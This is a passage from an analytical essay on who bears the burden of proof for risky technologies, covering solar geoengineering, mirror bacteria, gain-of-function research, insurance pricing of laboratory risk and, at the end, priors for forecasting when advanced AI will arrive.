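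Governments haven't agreed on whether to restrict solar geoengineering or study it further. The UN Environment Assembly, which includes all UN member states, has considered two resolutions on reflecting sunlight and adopted neither, as Lazard notes. The second, in 2024, called for more research, but some African countries argued for non-use instead. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief recommended a worldwide scientific review and a forum to build consensus on rules, without choosing between a pause and more outdoor testing. It put the chance of large-scale testing soon at "medium to high".

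Britain chose to fund research under close supervision. In May 2025 its Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds risky projects with public money, announced about £57 million for work on cooling the climate, including several small outdoor experiments. In one, a balloon would expose milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere and bring it all back without releasing any. The agency required researchers to publish an environmental assessment and consult local people before working outdoors. These requirements are close to what the SCoPEx committee had recommended.

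Several American states, including Tennessee in 2024 and Florida and Louisiana in 2025, have instead banned the deliberate release of substances to change the weather or the amount of sunlight. Some supporters of these laws falsely believed that the trails behind aircraft are secret chemical spraying, or "chemtrails". Tennessee's ban is a single sentence with no exception for research, so it prohibits harmless experiments as well as dangerous ones. State bans also don't prevent releases elsewhere, and the particles from those releases would spread around the world.

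Companies have also moved into the field. Mexico announced a ban in 2023 after an American start-up reportedly released sulphur particles over its territory. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particle. Such a company will hold much of the evidence on its product's safety, and its investors hope to sell the product to governments. If public bodies stop funding research, as the non-use agreement proposes, but private work continues, governments may have to judge the technology mainly on evidence from the companies selling it.

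## Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria do not exist, and most experts think it will take at least ten years before anyone can make one. In December 2024, 38 scientists asked researchers not to try to make one. Some of the people who raised the alarm had once hoped to make the organism themselves. The disputes over recombinant DNA, colliders and bird flu began when someone was about to run an experiment or had already run it, but this one began well before that stage.

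### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. The two forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but rotating one never makes it match the other. Living things mostly use one form of each molecule. Their proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. Molecules in a cell have to fit together to work, so a molecule's mirror form usually can't take its place.

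In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. Its parts would still fit each other, so in principle it could live and divide like an ordinary bacterium. Evolution can't produce one, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), because it works in small steps and can't reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. Chemists can make some mirror-image proteins and stretches of DNA, but not yet all the parts of a mirror bacterium. Nobody has assembled even an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts.

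Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or destroy mirror bacteria. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria and the amoebae that eat them might not be able to attack mirror bacteria either, and most antibiotics probably wouldn't work. Mirror bacteria could then cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants while spreading through the environment with little to limit their numbers. WHO thinks that treatments for people would be extremely difficult to develop and distribute, and that protecting every other affected species would probably be impossible.

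### How enthusiasts became objectors

Scientists noticed in 1992 that mirror organisms would resist attack from normal life, but for years many saw this as an advantage. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed mirror life as a self-contained system that would not affect other organisms. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, when Wired asked Church about mirror pathogens in 2010, he at first replied that they could not infect people. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that as recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. Chinese and European funders supported related work.

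The same year, Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological risks, including mirror bacteria. Ornes recounts in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that Esvelt took his worries to David Relman of Stanford in February 2022, hoping to hear that he had missed something, but Relman couldn't reassure him.

Both men signed the warning *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in the journal Science with a technical report of almost 300 pages. Church also signed, as did the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, and Thomas Inglesby, who had criticised the ferret flu experiments. The lead author, Katarzyna Adamala, had worked towards making mirror cells. The signatories thought scientists could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years. *Mirror Microbes Could End All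 Life on Earth*, in The Scientist, gives an estimated cost of about half a billion dollars.

"Confronting risks of mirror life", a 2024 paper in *Science*, concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria or other mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers".

### What would lift the restriction

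This rule requires proponents to prove safety. The signatories explained in detail how the harm could happen before demanding that proof, so they would also have met the burden of production under a two-step rule.

The rule is stricter than the Berg letter of 1974, which let scientists resume their experiments once they had found adequate ways to contain recombinant DNA. In an essay for Think Global Health, two of the signatories accept that biologists could make a mirror bacterium depend on nutrients found only in a laboratory. That might prevent an accident, but it would not stop a malicious person from using what they had learned from the work to make a version without the safeguard.

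The standard of proof is vague because it doesn't quantify "compelling evidence" or "extraordinary dangers". It is also unclear who would judge whether a proponent had met it. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar signed a similar statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". This standard is slightly more demanding, since a risk can be severe without being extraordinary.

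Proponents might also be unable to get the evidence without making the organism. Experts whom the British government consulted in January 2025 said that many of the risks would remain unknown unless mirror life were created. If that were true of all the important risks, the condition would be as circular as demanding direct proof that full-scale geoengineering is safe. But Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, point out that scientists can already study how mirror molecules interact with ordinary living systems. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, told Ireland that checking whether the immune system would detect mirror bacteria "shouldn't be hard" for a laboratory with funding. His organisation has listed similar questions that researchers could answer without bringing the creation of mirror life any closer.

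If tests showed that immune defences respond strongly to mirror molecules, much of the case for the restriction would disappear. So the condition could be met, although indirect tests will provide less evidence about how a mirror organism would behave in every soil and ocean.

### Whether the warning came too early

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he compares the warning to banning the transistor out of worry about cybercrime 30 years in the future. He also fears governments will overreact and hold back useful research.

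Many of the signatories once thought the same about survival, because mirror bacteria couldn't digest much of what ordinary bacteria eat. They changed their minds after concluding that the environment contains enough nutrients without handedness. Cooper and Sweere agree with Ellington that mirror bacteria would probably grow more slowly than their competitors. But a population grows whenever births exceed deaths, so slow growth might be enough if very little killed them. Cooper was one of the signatories and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which the signatories set up, so their article isn't an independent check. They admit that nobody knows whether the many unfamiliar substances in natural environments would poison a mirror organism.

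Ireland reports that computer simulations by Fady's organisation support the claim that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but that the evidence for immune evasion is less certain. The immune system distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones using sugar chains called glycans, whose handedness varies between species, so it may detect mirror molecules better than the claim of immune evasion implies.

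Others doubt that the organism is worth discussing yet. In Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026), Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, says nobody knows whether mirror bacteria would be viable or stable outside very controlled conditions. Another expert on the same panel took the threat "not at all" seriously because no one had come close to making mirror life. That is a good reason not to panic, but it doesn't justify dismissing a warning about the next 30 years. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the technical report says that well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life eventually if nobody raised serious concerns. Adamala says she could list the remaining steps, none of which relies on a breakthrough that might never happen.

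Ellington's comparison with the transistor fails mainly because a ban on mirror bacteria would give up fewer benefits. Banning the transistor would have meant losing modern electronics. The main proposed use for mirror bacteria is to make mirror-image drugs, and WHO thinks chemists could make enough of these drugs without the bacteria.

If mirror bacteria would be worth $10 billion more than the alternatives, the break-even probability is one in four million, using the earlier value for the loss of everyone alive. A sceptic might see only a 1 per cent chance that the warning is right about the biology, a 1 per cent chance that the bacteria would then get out, and a 1 per cent chance that they would then kill everyone. The combined probability is one in a million, which is still four times the break-even probability, though halving all three guesses would reverse the result. But if the extra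 benefit is close to zero, as WHO's assessment suggests, the restriction makes sense even for someone who thinks the signatories are very probably wrong.

### Molecules, ribosomes and organisms

The same calculation doesn't justify restricting mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. They may also make good drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly and is less likely to mount an immune response to them. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, sees "absolutely no reason to prohibit" such drugs. The UK Government's *Mirror life* (2025), a note on the January roundtable, distinguishes mirror molecules from anything that can copy itself and warns that a ban on all mirror-life research could end beneficial work.

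Almost everyone accepts that distinction, so the disagreement is about the steps in between. The most disputed step is building a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that makes proteins in cells. It could make mirror-image drugs easier to manufacture, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror bacterium. WHO reports that some scientists consider building one a red line. Fady would rather nobody made one, but says he could accept its use outside cells if researchers never put it into an organism.

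Besides opposing the organism itself, the signatories said in slides for the National Academies that nobody should fund or conduct research meant to establish "key enabling technologies" for it. Ellington's fear about useful research applies most strongly here. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, published in Nature in September 2025, Ting Zhu, a Chinese molecular biologist who works on mirror-image molecules, called for an urgent effort to bridge the opposing views. Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* quotes Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, as saying that "we should not restrict research too early".

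Proponents of making whole mirror organisms carry the burden of proof, while for individual mirror molecules it falls on anyone who wants a restriction. Scientists have not agreed who carries it for mirror ribosomes. A reasonable answer would depend on the alternatives. If chemists can make the same drugs nearly as well without a mirror ribosome, a company that wants to build one should have to show why it is needed.

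### From scientific statements to a funding ban

Scientists met to discuss the risks in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026) lists the official responses. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the signatories' recommendations in September 2025. In February 2026, a Chinese arms-control association and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, jointly called for international frameworks to guard against mirror life.

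International bodies have given advice but have not created binding rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In March 2026, well before anyone could make the organism, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for clear red lines and suggested a dedicated global forum. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, with chairs from the United States, South Africa, Europe and China, is drafting more detailed recommendations. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund provides its secretariat, so the objectors are helping to run a review of their own warning, much as CERN let its own staff review the safety of its collider. The conflict of interest is milder than CERN's because the objectors don't stand to profit from a ban, but the group would be more convincing with a secretariat that had not already taken a side.

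Several American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Fady told Ireland in February 2026 that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not yet declared a moratorium even on work that leads directly to mirror life.

The clearest government restriction came in July 2026, when a footnote in the United States government's gain-of-function policy listed the creation of mirror organisms among the outcomes barred from federal funding. Unlike the Science paper, the footnote sets no condition for lifting the ban. It also doesn't mention ribosomes or other intermediate steps, so officials who review proposals for such work will have to decide which steps the ban covers, a question on which scientists have not agreed. The ban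 does not apply to privately funded research.

Any wider ban would also need a way to catch people who break it. MacKenzie and colleagues warn that current methods can't identify mirror organisms, and propose detecting them with fluorescent dyes that emit light whose twist depends on the handedness of the molecules they bind to. Researchers could develop the test safely on ordinary cells.

### An inexpensive agreement

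Researchers agreed quickly partly because they had little to give up. Stopping the LHC would have wasted an expensive machine, and the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research interrupted ongoing projects. Mirror bacteria research had no working laboratory programme on that scale and no product to protect. Researchers who gave up the goal could still work on mirror molecules or ordinary synthetic cells. The signatories said that everyone they knew of who was trying to create mirror bacteria had stopped by mid-2025.

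The long wait before anyone can make mirror bacteria also helped, because restricting something nobody can do yet doesn't delay treatments or close laboratories. The wait gives researchers years to test the claims about immunity, but it also makes governments less inclined to act. Sana Zakaria of the research organisation RAND Europe found that many of the people she consulted thought it was too early to act. She asked what signs would show that it was no longer too early, and who would be responsible for watching for them.

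The agreement has required little sacrifice, so nobody knows whether it would hold once mirror bacteria became feasible and someone had invested heavily in them. Glass can imagine a future drug company promising to build mirror life that is "completely safe" and asking the public to trust its containment.

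## Which rules held up in these cases

Researchers gave up on making mirror bacteria within months of the warning, whereas the United States has changed its rules on gain-of-function research several times since 2012. The rule about who bore the burden of proof may explain part of that difference, but the circumstances also differed.

| Technology | Default | Who carried the burden | Who judged | What evidence could discharge it | What happened |
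|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Wait (1974–75), then go ahead with containment matched to the hazard | Researchers | NIH and university committees | Tests showing that a strain would stay contained; from 1979, a finding of "no significant risk" | NIH relaxed the rules from 1979; no documented harm |
| Particle colliders | Go ahead | Objectors, in court | Reviewers chosen by the laboratories; judges in the lawsuits | A coherent, technically competent account of the danger | Every lawsuit failed and the LHC ran |
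| Gain-of-function research | Go ahead at first; since 2014, wait or pass a review | Objectors at first, then researchers | Funding agencies and their advisers | From 2017, benefits that justified the risk; from 2026, proof that the work is outside the banned category | Repeated changes of policy, ending in a funding ban |
| Solar geoengineering | Wait, except for some small studies | Proponents | Nobody worldwide; local bodies and funders | An "adequate scientific basis", which nobody has defined | No large-scale use; Harvard abandoned SCoPEx |
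| Mirror bacteria | Wait | Proponents | Nobody formally; funders in practice | "Compelling evidence" against extraordinary dangers | Known projects stopped; the United States barred federal funding |

### Four tests

A rule for assigning the burden of proof held up if it did four things:

- It produced a decision, so that people knew whether the activity could go ahead.
- Later evidence did not overturn that decision.
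- Both sides could say in advance what would change the decision. Without this, proponents don't know which experiments to run and objectors don't know when to concede.
- The decision survived a change of government or judge.

A decision can hold up because nobody looked for evidence against it. Holding up means most when someone ran an experiment that could have contradicted the decision, as NIH's virologists did when they fed mice bacteria carrying a tumour virus.

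### Why a clean record proves little

The tests exclude whether a disaster happened, because its absence is weak evidence when the claimed risk was small. Suppose someone thinks a rule is equally likely to have been sound or to have recklessly allowed an activity with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. If no catastrophe follows, the probability that the rule was reckless falls only from 50 to 49.7 per cent. For a claimed risk of one in a million, the change would be too small to notice.

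A clean record is better evidence when people have done the same thing many times. If a million similar experiments with recombinant DNA caused no outbreak, and someone would have noticed one, the risk per experiment is probably below three in a million. The LHC has also produced an enormous number of collisions, but in the worst case that Giddings and Mangano considered, a trapped black hole would need about 300,000 years to destroy the Earth, so the collider's record so far is no evidence against that scenario. The evidence against it comes from the survival of old white dwarfs.

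Some failures would also leave nobody to record them. If people on 1,000 planets each adopted a rule with a one in ten chance of killing everyone on their planet, about 900 of the populations would survive, and their historians could report that the rule had worked perfectly.

Judging rules by the disasters that happen under them also favours rules that stop everything. A ban on all virology would prevent every accident in virology laboratories, but nobody could list the vaccines that would have been developed without it.

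Near misses are more informative. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, as well as three laboratory-linked SARS outbreaks after the original epidemic, in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. None started a pandemic, but they are good evidence against any rule that relies on containment never failing.

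### Scoring the rules

| Rule | Produced a decision | Later evidence left it standing | Both sides knew what would change it | Survived a new government or judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated | Yes (recombinant DNA) | Yes (recombinant DNA) | Not in 1976, yes from 1979 (recombinant DNA) | Yes (recombinant DNA) |
| Two-step | Yes (German collider case) | Yes (German collider case) | Mostly (German collider case) | Probably (later German ruling on the LHC) |
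| Objector-proves-danger | Yes (American collider case) | Yes (American collider case) | No (American collider case) | Partly (upheld on appeal for the LHC, dropped for bird flu) |
| Proponent-proves-safety | Partly (yes for mirror bacteria, no clear ruling on SCoPEx) | Too early to tell (mirror bacteria) | No (solar geoengineering) | Partly (gain-of-function research) |
| Expected-cost | No (gain-of-function research) | Nothing to overturn (gain-of-function research) | Yes, in principle (Brookhaven's collider) | Untested (no government used it in any of the five cases) |

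The graduated rule did best, though only one case supports its scores. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, reports Paul Berg's recollection that the debate turned when someone proposed estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the safeguards to it. Until then, the only options had seemed to be ending the pause or keeping it. One working group sorted experiments into six classes, from exchanges of genes that already happen in nature to experiments that nobody should do. People who disagreed about the most dangerous class could still agree about the others.

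Later evidence showed that many of the first containment levels were too strict. NIH had always meant to revise the levels as results came in, and the basic decision to proceed with safeguards stood, so the early strictness doesn't count against the rule. The rule's weakness was that it had no procedure for making those revisions, which delayed researchers by about two years.

The guidelines began under President Ford and lasted through the Carter and Reagan administrations, and a version was still in force when Peterson was writing in 2010. They also came to affect work that NIH did not fund. Joseph Califano, Carter's health secretary, told the Food and Drug Administration to announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their makers had followed the guidelines. This gave drug companies a reason to comply, even though no law required it.

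The two-step rule's scores look almost as good, but they come from a case in which the objector failed at the first step, so Germany's Constitutional Court never had to decide whether a proponent's answer to a serious objection was good enough. The argument over ferret flu came closest to testing the second step. Lipsitch and Inglesby described a specific route to a pandemic and put numbers on it, and Ron Fouchier answered in detail. Nobody was responsible for ruling on his answer, and the two sides' estimates still differed by a factor of up to 40 million. The two-step rule seems to filter out weak objections well, but it needs a judge to decide whether a serious objection has been answered.

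A rule that objectors must prove danger always produces a decision, because the activity goes ahead while people argue. Its weakness is that objectors may never learn what evidence would have been enough. The American appeals court called Walter Wagner's fears about the LHC speculative without explaining how specific a fear had to be. For bird flu research, the rule lasted only until a series of laboratory accidents worried the government.

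The proponent-proves-safety rule was the worst at making clear what would change the decision. Neither "adequate scientific basis" nor "compelling evidence" comes with a numerical threshold or a designated person to decide whether it has been met. For gain-of-function research, the United States Government did write down what a proponent had to show, but it kept changing the requirements. Researchers have carried the burden for the most dangerous work since 2014, through several changes of administration, but a five-year project that began in 2022 could have met the standard at the outset and faced a different one before it finished.

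The 2010 biodiversity decision on geoengineering has lasted much longer, probably because it is vague and non-binding, so governments can reaffirm it without doing anything.

The restriction on mirror bacteria has survived one change of government. Scientists proposed it in the last weeks of the Biden administration, and the Trump administration wrote it into funding policy. A later administration could remove it just as easily. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could lead to stronger government action. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) want American policymakers to pursue quicker measures and, because legislation and treaties take so long, to work on those at the same time. Their approach seems safer, since voluntary restraint will be hardest to maintain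 once mirror bacteria become feasible.

Nobody managed to complete an expected-cost calculation for gain-of-function research. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy NIH hired, put the yearly chance that an American laboratory accident would start a pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent. Gryphon estimated that an outbreak of a natural flu strain from a laboratory would kill 4 million to 80 million people. Multiplying the two ranges gives 80 to 80,000 expected deaths a year. Gryphon described the benefits only in words, so officials had no figure to weigh against those deaths. The expected-cost rule's one clear advantage is that people can use it to see what they disagree about. Anyone who rejects Richard Posner's conclusion about the Brookhaven collider can point to the probability or the dollar value that would reverse it.

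### What made the difference

Five cases are too few to distinguish between several explanations, especially because the cases differ in many ways, but they can rule out some simple answers.

A strong natural analogue helped the physicists most. White dwarfs gave them an answer to nearly every version of the black-hole objection, and no other technology had as good an analogue. Biologists had a partial one for recombinant DNA. Peterson notes that the Asilomar statement put DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature in the lowest containment category. But an analogue can also support the objector. Natural flu pandemics are the main reason to believe that an escaped flu virus could kill millions. Analogues also don't explain the outcomes of the lawsuits, most of which ended before a judge considered the physics.

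The best explanation for the graduated rule's success is that researchers could test the hazard in small steps. They could study weakened bacteria, then volunteers' guts, then a tumour virus in mice, and relax the rules for one category of experiment without relaxing the rest. Geoengineers can run the first few tests with balloons, but no small release would show what happens to the monsoon. Virologists can count infections among laboratory workers, but can't safely measure how often an infection with a new strain becomes a pandemic. So a graduated rule for either technology would work in the early stages, but there wouldn't be enough evidence to apply it to the later ones.

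Small tests aren't always necessary, since physicists in the collider dispute reassured most of their colleagues without any. But in both disputes that largely ended, proponents had either a strong natural analogue or a way to test the hazard gradually. Where they had neither, the argument continued or people avoided it by not building the technology.

The judge's independence made less difference to whether a decision lasted. NIH funded the research it was regulating, and CERN's own staff wrote most of its safety review, yet both decisions lasted. Harvard's external committee for SCoPEx was more independent, but the project never reached a first flight.

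Independence still matters. In 1975 NIH's advisory committee drafted rules that many people thought weaker than Asilomar's. Berg and other scientists complained, 48 biologists signed a letter of protest, and the committee tightened the draft that December. Outside critics were able to correct the draft because many biologists understood the experiments. Where fewer outsiders can check the work, the choice of judge matters more. The United States Government now requires an "independent third-party review body" for gain-of-function research, but leaves the agencies that fund the research to set up that body.

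Most of the trouble over SCoPEx arose because people objected mainly to the experiment's consequences for later policy, rather than to the experiment itself. The researchers could show that a kilogram of chalk was harmless, but not that governments would use the results wisely. Some critics of recombinant DNA had similar concerns, fearing that genetic engineering would distract society from changing unhealthy habits or let humans redirect evolution. Asilomar's organisers kept such questions off the agenda, which made agreement possible but left the critics unanswered. Peterson judges the conference a good model for assessing risks but a poor one for deciding whether society should develop a technology. That seems right, and it suggests giving the two questions to different bodies instead of asking an experimenter to answer both.

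How much people stood to lose by waiting probably mattered too. Peterson reports the view that the Asilomar approach could still work for a truly new field with no commercial interests and few enough scientists for a pause to hold. Research on mirror bacteria met all three conditions in 2024.

### Putting a price on the risk

In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017), Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie try to avoid the comparison that Gryphon could not make. They argue that the risk of an accident is easier to estimate than the benefit of research, because analysts can list the steps that lead from a broken glove to a pandemic but not the discoveries an experiment might produce. So they would estimate only the risk, convert it into money and add it to the cost of the project. Grant reviewers would then judge, as they already do, whether the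 science is worth the price.

One of their two ways to set the price is to make laboratories liable for accidents, even without negligence, and require them to buy insurance. At present the victims usually pay. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a site at Pirbright in England because of badly maintained drains. Prosecutors could not show that any particular party had been negligent, so the cost fell on the government, farmers and consumers. Liability without insurance wouldn't be enough, since a university couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic. Selgelid counts uncompensated harm against an experiment, so insurance would also answer part of that objection.

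The other way is for a public body to assess the risk and charge the laboratory directly. In *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, an earlier version of the proposal, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016) would convert deaths into money using the values governments already place on preventing a death. A direct charge could also cover deliberate misuse, where a court might never trace an attack to a published paper. Either way, they would raise research budgets to compensate, so that money moves from risky projects to safer ones without shrinking science as a whole.

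Neither paper works out a figure, but the flu estimates make it possible. Suppose a laboratory has a 2 in 10,000 chance of an infection each year, and each infection has a 5 per cent chance of starting a pandemic. That is a one in 100,000 chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. If the pandemic would kill 20 million people, at $5 million each, the loss is $100 trillion, and

charge = 1/100,000 × $100 trillion = $1 billion per laboratory-year

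No flu laboratory could pay a billion dollars a year, so the full charge would amount to a ban unless a funder thought the experiments were worth that much.

Insurance would cost far less than the full charge, but only because it would leave most of the damage uncovered. No insurer can cover $100 trillion, so Farquhar and colleagues accept a cap on liability. American nuclear operators, for example, must jointly cover more than $10 billion beyond their individual insurance. With a cap of $10 billion, the insurer's expected payout for a pandemic falls to $100,000 a year, or one ten-thousandth of the full charge. Farquhar and colleagues still expect a large enough cap to make laboratories more careful, but say regulators would have to handle the most extreme risks.

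The cap also weakens the incentive to improve safety. In simulations of a virus like the original COVID-19 strain, Cohen and colleagues found that testing laboratory workers once a week made an outbreak of 50 or more people 29 to 52 per cent less likely. If testing reduced the chance of a flu pandemic by the same proportion, it would cut the full charge by at least $290 million, but the capped premium by only $29,000 to $52,000. Their model laboratory has 20 workers, who would need about 1,000 tests a year. At $50 a test, that would cost about $50,000, so the laboratory would barely break even at best.

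Insurance pricing could do harm if it discouraged laboratories from reporting accidents. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding insurers to raise premiums after a report, or leaving recent accidents out of the central assessment. This protects reporting, but it also keeps premiums from reflecting some of the best evidence about which laboratories are dangerous.

Some burdens of proof remain under the proposal. Researchers must still persuade grant reviewers that their work is worth its new price. Under the insurance scheme, victims must show which laboratory the pathogen came from, though they no longer have to show negligence. The unresolved argument over the origin of COVID-19 suggests how hard it could be to trace the source. If an insurer expects most claims to fail, it will set the premium too low for the risk. The worst outcome from mirror bacteria or a collider would leave nobody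 alive to make a claim.

Most importantly, somebody has to establish the probability. Assuming the same 20 million deaths, Fouchier's estimate of one pandemic in 33 billion years gives a charge of about $3,000 a year, while Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate gives $10 billion. An insurer who can't tell which is right will probably demand a high premium or refuse cover. If insurance is compulsory, the laboratory then has to produce the evidence or stop. A public assessor in the same position would need an explicit rule. A sensible rule would start from the official accident record and reduce the charge for each safeguard that the laboratory can show works, so the laboratory, as the proponent, would bear the burden of proof for each safeguard.

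## AI timelines: who must show that advanced AI is near

When people began arguing over recombinant DNA, the LHC and the ferret flu strains, the technology existed or nearly did. AI that could replace the best human researchers does not exist yet, and people disagree about whether it will arrive next year or after 2045. The expected date affects what people are willing to do, since few governments would restrict an industry today over something they expected decades from now. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Until a few years ago, anyone with a short timeline faced a heavy burden of proof.

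### "Too wild" as a starting probability

The burden of proof fell on those who said advanced AI was near, usually on the grounds that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that predicting human-level AI before 2050 used to be a bold claim. She cites an 8,500-word post from 2016 that argued for only a 10 per cent chance by 2036.

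In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined where the burden of proof comes from. He defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and had in mind systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He put the chance of such AI at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

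Karnofsky had once found such forecasts too wild himself. He noticed that people who call a claim too wild usually have some simple comparison in mind that makes it look very unlikely. If a founder says that her start-up will be the next Google, the comparison is with the huge number of start-ups that were not. It gives a starting probability, or prior, and the prior determines how much evidence she needs:

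odds afterwards = odds before × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If a founder's claim starts with a probability of one in a million, it needs evidence with a strength of about a million to reach even odds. So someone who says that a forecast needs extraordinary evidence should be able to state its prior probability. Karnofsky went through the priors he could think of.

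### Centuries, growth and hype

Karnofsky gave a 15 to 30 per cent chance that this century is the most important in history in one sense or another, largely because of AI. But humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that a century picked at random is the most important is between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. If civilisation could last for billions of years, the chance is below one in 10 million.

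Karnofsky replied that this is not a random century. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history, and anyone who expects humanity to last billions of years should think that people alive now are among the very first. He suggested a 10 per cent chance that humans will launch a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation within 100 centuries, or one in 1,000 per century. Raising the probability for this century to 15 to 30 per cent takes evidence that is roughly 180 to 430 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and Karnofsky accepted that this left him with a burden of proof. However, an AI timeline doesn't require that claim, because AI could automate science in 2040 without making this the most important century of all.

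Another prior comes from economic growth. World output has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and in 2021 growth in rich countries was stagnating. AI that automated research might push growth to 100 per cent a year or more. Karnofsky said this contrast made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. But over thousands of years growth has mostly accelerated, and an Open Philanthropy report that extended the long-run trend projected explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Its author wanted the projection read loosely, because the model could not fully account for anything as sudden as the Industrial Revolution. Researchers also disagree about whether the older data show a steady acceleration. The history of growth therefore gives neither side much of a presumption.

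Another Open Philanthropy report, on past AI hype, found that enthusiasm for human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards treated it as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks. The early optimists were wrong, but contrary to popular belief, technologists have not promised human-level AI every decade since.

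A final version of the objection is that we should wait until a mature field of experts agrees, as climate scientists do. Karnofsky replied in *AI Timelines* (2021) that no such field existed and that waiting for one could use up the time available to prepare. He argued that AI researchers could not fill this role, because building a technology is different from forecasting it, and compared relying on them to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. He also thought that anyone who ignores every claim without a consensus behind it is sure to miss some of the most important ones early on. A crank could make the same argument, so it only helps someone who already has decent evidence.

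### Counting the years of effort

The most useful of these priors comes from a report by Tom Davidson for Open Philanthropy. Davidson asks what people would predict if they knew only how long researchers had been trying to build human-level AI, how much they had invested, and that they had not yet succeeded. His method adapts an old puzzle about how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far.

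The simplest version treats each year as one attempt. Let the chance of success in the first year be 1/N. Each failure makes the problem look a little harder, so after n failed years the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n). The chance of failing for m more years is then a product:

(N+n−1)/(N+n) × (N+n)/(N+n+1) × … × (N+n+m−2)/(N+n+m−1)

Almost everything cancels, leaving (N+n−1)/(N+n+m−1). Subtracting this from one gives the chance of success within m years:

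m / (N + n + m − 1)

Researchers usually date the field of AI to 1956, so n is now 70. If N is 300, the chance of success within ten years is 10/379, or 2.6 per cent. The odds against are 369 to 10, so evidence would have to favour success by about 37 to 1 to make it an even bet. Other values of N give different burdens:

| N | Chance within ten years | Evidence needed for even odds | Chance within one year | Evidence needed for even odds |
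|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.3% | 7 to 1 | 1.4% | 71 to 1 |
| 100 | 5.6% | 17 to 1 | 0.6% | 169 to 1 |
| 300 | 2.6% | 37 to 1 | 0.3% | 369 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 107 to 1 | 0.09% | 1,069 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1,007 to 1 | 0.01% | 10,069 to 1 |

Under this formula, a field reaches even odds of success N − 1 years after it starts. The sunrise puzzle uses N = 2, which would have given the pioneers of 1956 an even chance of success in their first year. With N = 300, the odds would become even in 2255, and with N = 10,000, around the year 12000. Choosing N means guessing how long hard scientific problems take, and values between 100 and 1,000 seem easiest to defend.

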